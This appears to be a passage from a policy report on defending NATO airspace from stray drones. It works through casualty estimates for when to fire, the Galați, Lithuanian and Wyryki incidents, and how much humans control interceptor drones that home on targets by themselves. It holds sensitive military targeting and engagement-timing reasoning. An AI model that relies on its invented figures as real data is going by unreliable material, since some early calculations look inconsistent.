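| Casualties if an armed drone comes down in the centre | 4 |
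| Casualties if an unarmed drone or a missed interceptor comes down in the centre | 0.2 |
| Chance that the interceptor hits | 70% |
| Chance that an armed drone's warhead still explodes on the ground after a hit | 50% |
| Chance that the target is really a crewed aircraft, with three people on board | 0.1% |

Anything that falls on the town's edge causes a quarter as many casualties as it would in the centre, and anything that falls on fields causes a hundredth as many. If the drone does not come down in the centre, it flies on and hurts nobody.

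Holding fire then results in 0.4 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.84 expected casualties. A hit over the centre brings down an armed drone half the time, and half of those warheads explode on the ground. A hit therefore causes an average of 1.15 casualties, which contributes 0.81 to the expected total after allowing for the 70 per cent chance of hitting. If the interceptor misses, the drone flies on, as dangerous as before, and the interceptor also falls.

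| Where the interceptor meets the drone | Harm from wreckage | Harm after a miss | Total if the crew fires | Total if it holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Town's edge | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.12 | 0.84 |

The totals include 0.002 for a mistaken target. On these figures the crew should fire over the fields and the town's edge, and hold fire over the centre. Firing early also leaves time for a second interceptor if the first misses over the fields. If the second also meets the drone over fields, the expected harm falls from 0.26 to about 0.09.

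Here, the crew should fire over the fields and the edge and hold fire over the centre, whatever the chance that the drone is armed, although the decision at the edge is close if the drone is unarmed. A higher chance that the drone is armed makes it more dangerous both to let it fly on and to drop it on the people below.

Two other inputs do change the answer over the centre. The crew should fire if the chance that the drone will come down there rises from 40 to about 60 per cent, for instance because it has started to descend. They should also fire if fewer than about 29 per cent of warheads explode on the ground after a hit. A force should measure that share on a test range before it deploys the weapon, because nobody can work it out in the few minutes before a shot.

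Crews need to know more about a drone's payload when a missed shot is itself dangerous. Suppose a fighter at the town's edge fires a missile that, if it misses, causes one casualty on average. The pilot should then fire only if the chance that the drone is armed exceeds about 38 per cent. The decision would depend on whether the operator judges the drone to be an attack drone or a decoy, because apparent attack drones are armed 74 per cent of the time and apparent decoys 26 per cent.

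Where the wreckage will land is also only roughly predictable. A drone that breaks up at 300 metres while flying at 185 km/h takes about eight seconds to fall and lands up to 400 metres further on. If its wings survive, it may glide for a couple of kilometres, so a drone hit just short of the town could come down inside it. This is a good reason for the sample order to ban interceptor attacks within 5 km of the town, even though the simple comparison favours firing at the edge.

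### Two limits of the arithmetic

Expected casualties alone are not a sufficient basis for firing. With the same figures, firing over the fields would still lead to fewer expected casualties even if there were about a one-in-five chance that the target was a crewed aircraft. No government should take that risk with innocent people in the air. The crew must therefore positively identify a target before comparing expected harms.

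Governments may also regard harm from their own weapons as worse than harm they fail to prevent. If they count it three times as heavily, the crew should hold fire at the town's edge. There is some reason for this, because people on the ground have not agreed to bear the risk of a shot, and a state chooses whether to fire but not whether a stray drone arrives. But if the crew holds fire and the drone injures someone, that person is no better off because the drone was Russian. A moderate extra weight seems defensible, as long as officials set it in advance and do not use it afterwards to excuse every decision to hold fire.

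### Galați, 29 May 2026

Two Romanian F-16s took off at 01:19 that night with a helicopter in support, and the pilots had permission to fire throughout the alert, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence. Radar picked up the drone at 01:46, about 19 km from the border. It entered Romania at 01:52 and disappeared from radar at 01:56. The first emergency calls came about three minutes later. The drone had hit the tenth floor of a block of flats, injuring two people and starting a fire.

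The pilots' permission was conditional. President Nicușor Dan said in Romania Insider's *Galați drone crash* (2026) that the forces had standing orders to shoot the drone down as soon as they could without risking civilian casualties or damage on the ground. Maxim said a later analysis found no real opportunity to engage it safely.

Officials gave several reasons for not shooting the drone down. The pilots had only those four minutes, and the city was only 10 km from the border. The interim defence minister, Radu Miruță, argued in Secunda TV's *De ce nu a fost doborâtă drona militară rusească* that a missile would have brought the drone down in the middle of Galați and done more damage. Știrile ProTV reports that Maxim told reporters Romanian forces may not fire a projectile that would enter a neighbour's airspace. This ruled out some shots near the border, where the drone was furthest from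 the city.

The danger of falling debris explains why the pilots held fire near the flats, but it explains less well why they did so earlier in the flight. The drone crossed the Danube near the villages of Grindu and I.C. Brătianu, well short of the city. There, the lack of time and the ban on firing towards Ukraine probably mattered more.

Maxim's comparison between debris and impact also depends on whether the drone is armed. Shooting at an empty decoy can easily be worse than leaving it alone, because the missile adds a warhead where there was none. If an armed drone is already heading for a block of flats, hitting it makes things worse only if its warhead survives and lands somewhere more crowded, or if the missile itself does the damage. The pilots did not know which kind of drone they were following or where it would come down, so holding fire over the city was reasonable.

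Romania also had a Merops system, whose interceptor drones are meant for this kind of target, but did not use it. According to Antena 3, Maxim said that the military was still bringing Merops into its defences and would not have launched it anyway because of the risk of an explosion above Galați. A target's warhead could still explode if an interceptor drone hit it instead of a missile.

Merops could have helped if a crew had been ready to meet the drone outside the city. A 250 km/h interceptor launched from the edge of Galați as the drone crossed the border at 150 km/h would have met it after a minute and a half, more than 6 km from the city. Radar had given six minutes' notice before the crossing, so the crew could have prepared and even launched earlier. The crew would still have needed an approved target, a clear area below and a way to stop the interceptor from flying into Ukraine.

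An incident on 25 April had given reason to prepare for a drone in the city. An earlier statement by the Romanian Ministry of National Defence said that residents had reported an object falling in Galați while fighter pilots nearby had permission to engage drones. Investigators later attributed that drone, too, to Russia.

Nobody has established why the May drone flew to Galați. Dan said Ukrainian air defences had intercepted it and changed its path, but Miruță had no information to confirm this, according to European Pravda's *Romanian government cannot confirm their president's claims that Russian drone was downed* (2026). If Dan was right, a shot that damages a drone without destroying it can send it towards people who were not in danger before. A full calculation of expected harm should include that possibility.

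### Lithuania, 10–11 November 2026

The Lithuanian military spotted a drone at about 01:20 on 11 November. It flew in from Belarus, crossed briefly into Poland, then turned sharply north and re-entered Lithuania. According to tv3.lt, the warning Belarus sent at 22:47 concerned other objects, which never crossed the border. So there is no longer any reason to think the alert along this drone's route came an hour and a half late.

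Pilots on NATO's air defence mission identified the drone by eye around Kaunas. The military decided not to destroy it there because falling debris could have caused damage in the city, Premeneckas said in tv3.lt's *Biržų rajone*. Once the drone had left the built-up area and was heading towards Panevėžys, the jets tried twice to destroy it. By then conditions had worsened, and they had to make several passes.

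One missile missed and came down in the Biržai district. A technical problem occurred during the second attempt, and the jet landed safely with its missile, according to Jauns.lv's *NATO iznīcinātājam, kas ar otro raķeti mēģinājis notriekt dronu virs Lietuvas*. General Raimundas Vaikšnoras, Lithuania's chief of defence, would not confirm whether the second missile had failed to launch. The drone flew on across Latvia and Estonia and, as far as the Lithuanian military knew, into Russia.

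Lithuania's defence minister thought the drone was most likely a Ukrainian one that had strayed on its way to attack targets in Russia. If so, it was probably armed, which would have been a reason both to stop it and to avoid bringing it down on a city. The two failed attempts strengthen the case for holding fire over Kaunas, because the missile that missed over the countryside might have landed in the city had it been fired there.

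However, the pilots had their best view of the drone when it was least safe to fire, and the view had worsened by the time they reached less populated country. The comparison for the hypothetical town assumes the same chance of a hit everywhere, but over Lithuania that chance probably fell the longer the pilots waited.

The countryside was also inhabited. In tv3.lt's *„Atrodo, čia pat, virš galvos“*, residents describe the drone and a pursuing jet passing over houses in Panevėžys. Another resident says the drone flew over homes five to ten minutes after people in Vabalninkas had heard an explosion. These are unverified accounts from social media, but they show why "outside the city" is too vague an instruction. Pilots need to know where the gaps between settlements are and how far a missile could fly beyond the target.

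### The house at Wyryki

In September 2025, a missile hit a house in Wyryki-Wola, a village in eastern Poland, while allied fighters were pursuing Russian drones. Prosecutors in Lublin announced on 10 September 2026 that an F-35 pilot had fired the missile, an AIM-9X Sidewinder, and that it had unintentionally hit the roof, where its warhead exploded on contact, according to TVN24's *Rakieta z F-35 uderzyła w dom. Koniec śledztwa*. One early account had blamed a missile from a Polish F-16.

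The explosion badly damaged the house and also damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars, but injured nobody. A military police laboratory's findings leave no serious doubt about the type of weapon or the source of the explosion. It is still unclear why the missile went astray, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) reports that the public will not learn whether a person or the equipment was at fault.

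The prosecutors closed the case because the commander and pilots had acted within their legal powers. They called the damage an "unavoidable" side effect of responding to a direct threat. Their decision settles the question of criminal guilt, but not whether the shot was worth the risk. The operational commander had ordered the shot to protect populated places from drones, and the defenders' missile then exploded on a home. Compensation can repair the roof, but the family might have been killed if they had been upstairs.

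The case also shows how long a missile's remains can lie unnoticed. In March 2026, a resident of nearby Krzywowierzba found metal debris that the military police thought probably came from another allied missile fired that night. After each shot, the authorities should search along the weapon's path as well as below the interception point.

### What a missile, a gun and an interceptor drop

All three weapons can bring down the target with its warhead intact. They differ mainly in what else falls.

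| Weapon | What falls after a hit | What falls after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Air-to-air missile | The drone and fragments of the missile | A missile weighing some 85 kg, possibly with a live warhead, perhaps kilometres away |
| Gun | The drone and every shell that missed it | All the shells, spread along the line of fire |
| Interceptor drone | The drone and pieces of the interceptor | A small aircraft, possibly with a live warhead, which the crew may be able to steer |

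An F-16's cannon fires about 100 shells a second, so most of the shells from even a successful one-second burst will fall somewhere. Some anti-aircraft shells explode in the air after a few seconds, which greatly reduces the danger but still scatters fragments. Guns are therefore best used over water or a large empty area. Maxim also pointed out that Romania's guns have a short range, so they may not be near enough to the drone.

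Nobody can steer a Sidewinder to a safe place after it misses. An interceptor drone is slower, so it has less energy when it falls. According to Adevărul's *Generalul Grumaz, după cel mai grav incident de la Galați*, a Merops interceptor locks on at about 1 km and explodes close to its target. If it loses the target before then, the crew might send it back or bring it down in a field, provided the link still works and the design allows it. The order should name that place in advance, because an interceptor that runs out of power over the town will fall there too.

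For the hypothetical drone, the interceptor is the best of the three if the crew can intercept the drone over the fields. Over the centre, the interceptor's advantage is small because most of the danger comes from the drone itself.

### "Assume it is armed" or "wait for open ground"

Officials could give crews one of two simple rules. Under "assume it is armed", crews treat every drone as dangerous, and people often take this to mean that they should shoot as soon as they can. Under "wait for open ground", crews let a drone fly on until its wreckage can fall where nobody lives.

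Assuming that a drone is armed is clearly right for people on the ground. The evacuation at Ciușlea turned out to be unnecessary, but it only inconvenienced residents, while approaching an intact warhead could have killed them. The assumption is also a reason for a crew to shoot early over fields. Over a city, it should make the crew reluctant to shoot, because the warhead could fall on a street.

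Waiting has worked several times. The F-16 near Padina fired over open ground at 11:02 on 24 July, 83 minutes after radar first detected the drone, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Drone Neutralized by Romanian Air Force Pilot in National Airspace*. On 16 August, a Spanish F-18 shot down another drone 17 minutes after detection, and the debris probably fell between two villages, the ministry reported. The Gerbera over Lithuania in September was heading towards Kaunas when the Italian jets destroyed it, and Babel's *NATO fighters shoot down drone in Lithuanian airspace for the first time* mentions no injuries or damage.

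Only part of the 83 minutes before the Padina shot was deliberate waiting, because a Eurofighter had already fired at the drone and missed. Jurnalul's *Cine a distrus drona care a survolat România?* (2026) reports that the drone crossed several counties in that time, and that the army had to explain at a press conference why it had not been able to fire earlier. If the drone's engine had failed, it could have fallen on anyone along the route.

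Waiting to shoot until a drone is over open ground is safe only if it will probably fly on past the people below and the defenders can keep tracking it. The drone at Galați came down in the city, so there was no open ground left to wait for. If a drone is approaching a town over fields, the crew should shoot while the wreckage would still fall on the fields.

The two rules work better together. A crew should treat the drone as armed, attack it as early as possible over open ground, and hold fire over the town while the drone seems likely to fly on. If it starts to descend towards people, an interceptor already following it should attack when a hit is likely to reduce the harm. There would be no time to launch one at that point, since a drone diving from 300 metres may hit the ground in less than ten seconds.

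The sample order would need an exception for this last case, because it bans every attack within 5 km of the town. The operational commander should approve the exception before the watch begins, based on tests of what the interceptor does to a warhead. The commander should also give the crew a map of the areas where wreckage may fall, with houses, roads and fuel tanks marked, so nobody has to decide during the flight whether a scattered village counts as open ground.

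## What the human decides when the interceptor guides itself

An interceptor drone can fly the last part of its route on its own, so people have to settle most questions about the target before then. Suppose the operations centre has declared the hypothetical propeller drone hostile, no civil aircraft is nearby, and the drone is over open fields. The decisions left to the crew depend on how their interceptor works and how many seconds remain.

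### One interception, stage by stage

Three systems show how the work can be divided between people and software. Poland and Romania have fielded Merops, a system from Perennial Autonomy, a US company that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded in 2023, according to Military Times' *Video purportedly shows Ukrainian unit running down Russian Shahed* (2026). Intelic, a Dutch software company, tested its Nexus control system with an interceptor drone at a disused airbase in late September 2026. In Europe, a US Army air defence brigade has been assessing IonStrike, an interceptor from the US company DZYNE Technologies.

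The table follows one interception in human-authorised mode.

| Stage | What software does | What a person does | Can a person still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | Combines sensor data into a track | Checks that the track is steady | Yes |
| Classification | Suggests what the object is | Declares it hostile or asks for more evidence | Yes |
| Assignment | Proposes an interceptor and a meeting point | Approves an attack on this track | Yes |
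| Launch | Blocks the launch if it breaks a set limit | Gives the order | Yes |
| Flight | Steers towards the meeting point | Watches, and steers or recalls the interceptor if the design allows | Yes, while the link works |
| Target lock | Finds and follows the target with the interceptor's own sensor | Checks that it is the approved target | Only if the link works and the design accepts a recall |
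| Commit point | Continues the attack | Makes the last possible decision to call it off | Not after this point |
| Hit or recovery | Detonates the warhead, or turns away after a miss | Checks the result and decides whether to try again | Only a further attempt |

In human-supervised mode, software also classifies the target and assigns the interceptor.

Forces News reports from a demonstration in Poland that Merops can take its first cue from many types of radar. This makes it easy to add to an existing defence, but the crew depends on whichever radar they have. They need to know where its coverage ends, since a track that first appears at that edge may have started somewhere else.

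In the Intelic test, Nexus used several radars, sensors and cameras to identify a mock target, and a reconnaissance drone then checked it with image recognition, according to Military Times. A person made the final decision to launch. A separate drone can give that person a longer look at the target than the interceptor's own camera can during a head-on approach. But it must already be flying near the border, because launching it from the town after the alarm would use up much of the time it was meant to save.

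When an interceptor is assigned to a target, the person's approval should apply to one numbered track. Andargachew (2026) reports in *Army Air Defenders assess IonStrike interceptors to support Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* that IonStrike's operator can abort an attack or send the interceptor after a different target. The US Army presents this as a way to launch earlier without wasting the interceptor if the first target turns out to be friendly. The feature is useful, but sending the interceptor after a second object is a new decision to attack, which the approval for the first object does not cover.

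When the interceptor takes over guidance at target lock, it can also end up following something other than the approved target. The centre approves a radar track, but the interceptor follows a source of heat, a radar echo or a radio signal. If a light aircraft is close to the drone, a heat sensor may pick up the aircraft's engine instead. The control station should therefore compare the position of the object being followed with that of the approved track, and order a recall if they differ by more than a set distance.

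Crews should also plan for misses. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* gives reported interception rates as high as 95 per cent against Shahed-type drones. But in April 2026 a Romanian field test of Merops failed, and the military blamed the target's manoeuvres. Business Insider's *Ukraine proved this drone-killer works* describes an earlier trial in Poland in which a Surveyor interceptor missed a replica Shahed, looped round for another attempt and then parachuted to the ground while the target flew on. Over a populated strip, the commander should decide beforehand whether an interceptor may loop round by itself, because the second attack would happen in a different place, perhaps above a village.

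### Where "autonomous" only means homing

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and descriptions of interceptors support this claim. According to TWZ's *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*, Merops's Surveyor interceptors can operate autonomously or under remote control. Inside Unmanned Systems more precisely describes automatic terminal guidance, in which the interceptor steers itself during the final approach. On this evidence, "autonomous" in Merops refers mainly to flying and homing after somebody has chosen a target.

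Forces News reports that the Surveyor interceptor can "seek out targets autonomously", which could mean more than homing. A Surveyor that searches an area and attacks whatever it finds is selecting the target, but one that searches only for the drone the crew has approved is still just homing. None of these accounts specifies who approves each Merops target or whether the crew can stop an attack after the interceptor locks on.

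| System | What works automatically | Who decides to attack | Can a person stop it in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merops | Flight and homing | Not specified | A pilot can steer it remotely; unclear after lock |
| Intelic test | Identification and homing | A person decided to launch | Not specified |
| IonStrike | Flight and homing | The operator, through the army's existing control systems | Yes, according to the US Army |

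The Intelic entry could change without new hardware. Maurits Korthals Altes, the company's founder, said the process could be fully autonomous. He was talking about removing the human decision to launch, which is a much larger step than letting an interceptor home on its target. A government that buys such a system should therefore ask who can turn off the requirement for a human decision, and whether the control station records the change.

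A Swedish strike drone is a clearer case of a weapon selecting its own target. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone did this within an area people had drawn on a map. An interceptor could work the same way inside an engagement zone, and an observer on the ground might be unable to distinguish its homing from that of an interceptor whose target a person had chosen.

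Merops interceptors can also home on a target when jamming cuts their links, according to Military Times. This makes them more useful against Russia, which jams widely, but the crew may be unable to recall an interceptor once its link is cut. In peacetime, an interceptor that loses its link before locking onto a target should turn away. The choice is harder after it has locked on, because an enemy could protect a drone by jamming if interceptors always turned away, but nobody could stop a mistaken attack if they always continued. For a single drone over a country at peace, turning away is the better default, because the defenders may be able to launch another interceptor.

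### Where the commit point falls

A Merops interceptor reportedly locks on at about 1 km. Suppose a person needs three seconds to recognise a mistake and send a recall, and the interceptor needs another two to receive it and turn clear. The commit point is then five seconds before impact. The figures below assume an interceptor flying at 282 km/h.

| Approach | Closing speed | Time from lock to impact | Distance from target at the commit point |
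|---|---|---|---|
| From behind a 185 km/h drone | 97 km/h | 37 seconds | 135 m |
| Head-on to a 185 km/h drone | 467 km/h | 8 seconds | 650 m |
| Head-on to a 500 km/h drone | 782 km/h | 5 seconds | 1,090 m |

When the interceptor approaches from behind, the operator has about 32 seconds after the lock to look at the image and call off the attack, but in a head-on approach she has less than three. Against the fast drone, the interceptor passes its commit point before it locks on, so the lock comes too late for her to check the target. The centre therefore has to identify such a target before the interceptor gets within about a kilometre of it, and in practice before the interceptor takes off.

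A designer could move the commit point closer to the target by letting the operator disarm the warhead, which may take less time than turning the interceptor away. The recall command should do both, because a Surveyor can also destroy its target by collision. Even with its warhead disarmed, an interceptor about a metre long could bring down a light aircraft if it hit one at that speed.

IonStrike's abort function needs testing at the closing speeds the crew will face. The brigade planned to examine it in the summer of 2026, along with radar cueing, the reload process and the weapon's effect on representative drones. Recalling an interceptor halfway through its flight would show that the link works, but the crew also needs to know the latest moment at which a recall has succeeded, both when the interceptor approaches the drone head-on and when it approaches from behind.

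### How much time is left for a decision

Military Times gives Merops a maximum speed of 280 km/h, and TWZ gives over 280 km/h. The propeller drone's speed of 185 km/h is an assumption. The drone that hit Galați averaged about 150 km/h over Romania, and a drone at that speed would give defenders more time.

A reasonable upper speed for the fast drone is 500 km/h at medium altitude. In *NATO Needs a Drone-Interceptor Squadron*, Bronk (2026) describes a trial flight in which he intercepted simulated Geran-4-class drones flying at up to 270 knots (500 km/h) at medium altitude and 220 knots (407 km/h) at lower altitude. Because the targets were simulated, these speeds are weaker evidence than radar measurements of the Russian drones.

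At 185 km/h, the propeller drone covers the 20 km to the town in 6 minutes 29 seconds. If an interceptor starts 5 km behind it, it closes the gap at 97 km/h and catches the drone in 3 minutes 6 seconds. To intercept the drone before it reaches the town, the crew therefore has 3 minutes 23 seconds to detect it, identify it, authorise the attack and launch. The sample order forbids interceptions within 5 km of the town, which cuts the available time to 1 minute 46 seconds.

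| Drone and approach | Latest time for the hit | Interceptor's flight | Time left to detect, identify and authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h, chase from 5 km behind, hit at the town | 6 min 29 s | 3 min 6 s | 3 min 23 s |
| 185 km/h, chase from 5 km behind, hit 5 km out | 4 min 52 s | 3 min 6 s | 1 min 46 s |
| 185 km/h, head-on from the town, hit 5 km out | 4 min 52 s | 1 min 4 s | 3 min 48 s |
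| 500 km/h, chase from behind | 2 min 24 s at the town | Cannot catch it | None |
| 500 km/h, head-on from the town, hit 5 km out | 1 min 48 s | 1 min 4 s | 44 s |

All these times start when the drone crosses the border and assume the interceptor reaches its top speed at once. Chase times depend heavily on that assumption. At the 250 km/h from the earlier examples, closing a 5 km gap takes 4 minutes 37 seconds, which leaves 15 seconds for everything else if the hit has to be 5 km out. The interceptor also flies 14.5 km during the faster chase. Army Times' *US Army turns to Ukraine-tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026) gives Merops a range of roughly 5 to 20 km, so a chase could use most of it.

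The crew therefore has to choose between more time before launch and more time after the lock. Launching from the edge of town gives the centre two more minutes to identify the drone, while launching from a truck near the border gives the operator longer to call the interceptor back. The head-on approach from the town is better if the centre has tracked the drone from a known launch site, but launching near the border is better if the centre needs the interceptor's camera to rule out a crewed aircraft.

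The 500 km/h drone reaches the town in 2 minutes 24 seconds. TWZ describes Merops as fast enough to intercept jet-powered drones that can exceed 300 km/h, but Merops flies at 282 km/h, so it could intercept them only from ahead or from the side. If Merops is launched from the town, the centre has 44 seconds to decide, but the radio call and other checks for a possible pilot take 70 seconds. If radar detected the drone 10 km before the border, the centre would gain another 72 seconds and could finish the checks. Without that warning, nobody could responsibly approve the attack unless the drone's history had already shown what it was.

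Bronk's own solution keeps people closer to the target. He proposes a NATO squadron of two-seat jet trainers such as the Czech L-39NG, which can reach 300 knots (about 556 km/h). One person would fly the aircraft while the other searched with a stabilised sensor. The sensor operator would have time to study even a fast drone if the jet was already in the air, but a crew on the ground could not take off and catch it in 2 minutes 24 seconds.

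### Twenty drones and one operator

Twenty propeller drones that cross the border together leave the same 3 minutes 48 seconds as one, so a single operator at the edge of town has about 11 seconds for each. If checks with civil controllers take the first 70 seconds, she has about eight. Against twenty drones flying at 500 km/h, she would have two seconds for each.

If an operator needs 30 seconds to assess each track properly, she can approve attacks on seven of the 20 drones in the time available, and the other 13 fly on. Three operators with up to seven tracks each could handle the whole group. The timing of the raid matters as much as its size, because if the 20 drones cross one minute apart, a single operator has a minute for each.

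The workload is much heavier if she also has to fly each interceptor. Suppose a pilot launches the first one 30 seconds after the drones cross and steers it to a head-on hit 11 km from the town. She can fly a second to a hit 6.7 km out, but a third would arrive only 4 km from the town. One pilot could therefore stop two drones beyond the 5 km limit, even if she never missed. Homing that lets her launch several interceptors in turn would save far more time than removing the need for her approval.

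Much of the delay in a real defence also comes from passing messages. Ukrainian forces still sometimes relay operational decisions by chat app or phone, and Anika Kempter, an engineer at Intelic, told Military Times that replacing human communication with autonomous systems saves minutes. Nexus puts detection, checking and interceptors on one control panel, so it can save those minutes and leave the decision with a person, as it did in the Dutch test. Governments should try this before they conclude that a person is too slow.

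A crew may also run out of interceptors before the operator runs out of time. The IonStrike test launcher holds four, so an operator with one launcher could approve four attacks, and engaging twenty drones would take at least five launchers. The brigade wants a version that holds 12, and larger launchers will bring more decisions to each operator.

### Approving every target

A rule that a person must approve every target suits the drone incursions into NATO airspace so far. Apart from the Polish raid of September 2025, most of the drones crossed alone or in small groups, and a trained operator with several minutes has time to make a real decision. She can also use information that the software lacks, such as a telephone call about a rescue flight. If she is unsure, the interceptor does not attack. The rule also fits Romanian law.

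Doubts about the technology support the same rule. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that humans should make the final decision to use force. An unreliable interceptor could, for example, mistake a light aircraft for a drone.

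Requiring individual approval becomes dangerous when there are more drones than a person can assess. Under the invented casualty figures used earlier for the town, attacking a drone over fields leaves 0.26 expected casualties and holding fire leaves 0.84. If a lone operator attacks only seven of twenty drones over fields, the expected total is 12.7 casualties. If the crew attacks all twenty there, the total is 5.2. A government that insists on individual approval has to accept the additional expected casualties or provide more operators.

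Adding operators is the better answer in peacetime, because two extra people with screens cost little compared with a launcher. It does not help against twenty jet drones, when each of the three operators would have about six seconds per target. At that pace an operator can press a button for each track but cannot check any of them, so the log would record twenty unchecked button presses as human decisions.

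### Setting limits and supervising

Supporters of human-supervised mode want people to use their judgement earlier, when they have time. A commander can spend a day choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, with maps and legal advice. Writers in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argue for dropping the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop". They think these terms falsely suggest that humans oversee an attack continuously, which doesn't happen even with existing conventional weapons. They would emphasise the judgement of the people who authorise the weapon's use and answer for it.

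A pilot who fires a Sidewinder missile cannot call it back, and few people regard that as a loss of human control. An interceptor that a supervisor can stop for most of its flight may give people more control than the missile does. Supervised mode may also be the only mode fast enough to counter a large raid of jet drones, and it does not depend on a tired operator pressing a button every few seconds.

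But the pilot with the Sidewinder has already looked at one particular aircraft and decided to attack it. The comparison shows that nobody has to watch a weapon all the way to its target, but not that software may choose the target. A commander who sets a speed range and a boundary has not decided anything about a light aircraft that enters the strip twelve hours later.

Supervising several interceptors at once is also difficult. If four interceptors approach four targets head-on, the supervisor has less than three seconds after each lock to notice a mistake, and several locks may happen at once. A single command to pause all attacks would help, but only with interceptors that had not passed their commit points. Human-supervised mode is therefore defensible only where weapons free would be, such as over a small isolated site closed to all other flights or during a mass attack in wartime,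 and is poorly suited to the strip beside the town.

### Approving a group or a raid

One approval could cover several drones. If sensors have followed twenty drones from the same Russian launch site, the evidence about them is largely the same, and an operator who examines it twenty times learns little more than she did the first time. She would do better to spend the 3 minutes 48 seconds looking for any track that does not belong with the others. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons similarly allowed a person to select targets as a group. If a semi-autonomous interceptor or other uncrewed weapon lost its link, the directive barred it from attacking individual targets or "specific target groups" that an authorised person had not already selected.

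The danger is in how she defines the group. If each track has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a crewed aircraft and the errors are independent, a group of twenty has about a 2 per cent chance of including at least one. A mistake that affects several tracks at once could be worse. In the near miss of 30 July, an officer who approved "everything in that group" would have approved an attack on the Ukrainian MiG as well as the missile.

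The person authorising the interceptors should approve a closed list of numbered tracks. A track that joins the raid later would need its own approval, and a track the radar loses would come off the list until someone identifies it again. The approval should expire after a few minutes. Within the list, software could choose which interceptor attacks which drone and send a second interceptor after a miss, since a person has already approved every target.

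Approving a closed list of targets takes longer than approving a general description of the raid, and drones that arrive late may get through while the operator considers them. These drawbacks are acceptable in peacetime. On balance, NATO forces should approve targets one by one when drones come singly, use closed lists for larger groups, and keep human-supervised mode for places and times when a crewed aircraft could not be there.

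### What US policy requires

*G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO's Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026) reports that US forces train with and field the Merops interceptor alongside Polish and Romanian forces. The US forces follow a Pentagon directive that does not bind their allies, so two crews using the same interceptor may work under different policies.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define one level for every weapon. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). An interceptor that only homes on a drone chosen by its crew would probably count as semi-autonomous.

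Three senior Pentagon officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. It also exempts some weapons that select their own targets under an operator's supervision. To qualify, these supervised weapons must attack only "materiel targets" (objects rather than people), in local defence against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. They must protect staffed installations, or ships, vehicles and other platforms with people on board.

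A supervised interceptor guarding an American base in Poland would fit this exemption, even if its launcher stood some distance from the base. The invented town is a harder case, because the directive mentions installations and platforms but not towns. If the town does not qualify, the Pentagon may still field the weapon there after the senior review. The exemption does not authorise anyone to fire, and an exempt weapon must still pass realistic tests.

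Other parts of the directive matter more to a crew at night. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or stop or prompt for further input. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system does. A screen that displays "engaging" without showing whether the interceptor is waiting for approval would not meet this requirement.

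Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a statement NDTV republished, that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, pointed out that the directive's earlier version contained no such requirement, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves room for a human to supervise instead. Critics want tighter rules, and *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, argues that the 2023 text could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them.

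The policy may have changed already, so anyone relying on the exemption would need to check whether a new text has replaced it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by around the start of September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April, according to the same Bloomberg report. The revised doctrine describes a possible move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a shift from human-authorised towards human-supervised mode. The doctrine does not permit any particular interceptor to work that way.

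Approval of new counter-drone weapons is also getting faster. The US Army took 142 days to make Merops a programme of record, with an established place in its procurement plans (Newdick, 2026, *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*). A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to review a warhead lawyers already know, but it is very little time to review software that classifies objects as drones, especially if the maker updates it every few weeks.

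### NATO's principles and the Geneva talks

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility and for the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The second principle supports a recall function for interceptors. Neither principle requires a person to approve each target, so all three approaches could comply.

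The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative puts more emphasis on speed. US Army Europe and Africa and NATO's Allied Land Command lead this plan for defending the alliance's eastern border. Andargachew, a US Army captain, describes it as relying on uncrewed and "minimally manned" systems, with a network that uses live data to speed up decisions. He does not specify who would make those decisions. A faster network could give an operator more time to examine a target, or a commander could use it as a reason to remove the operator from the decision.

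The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. After the Geneva talks in November 2026, it called for a ban on those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and for restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since 2021 it has proposed that these restrictions cover the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the presence of civilians, and that people be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off in time.

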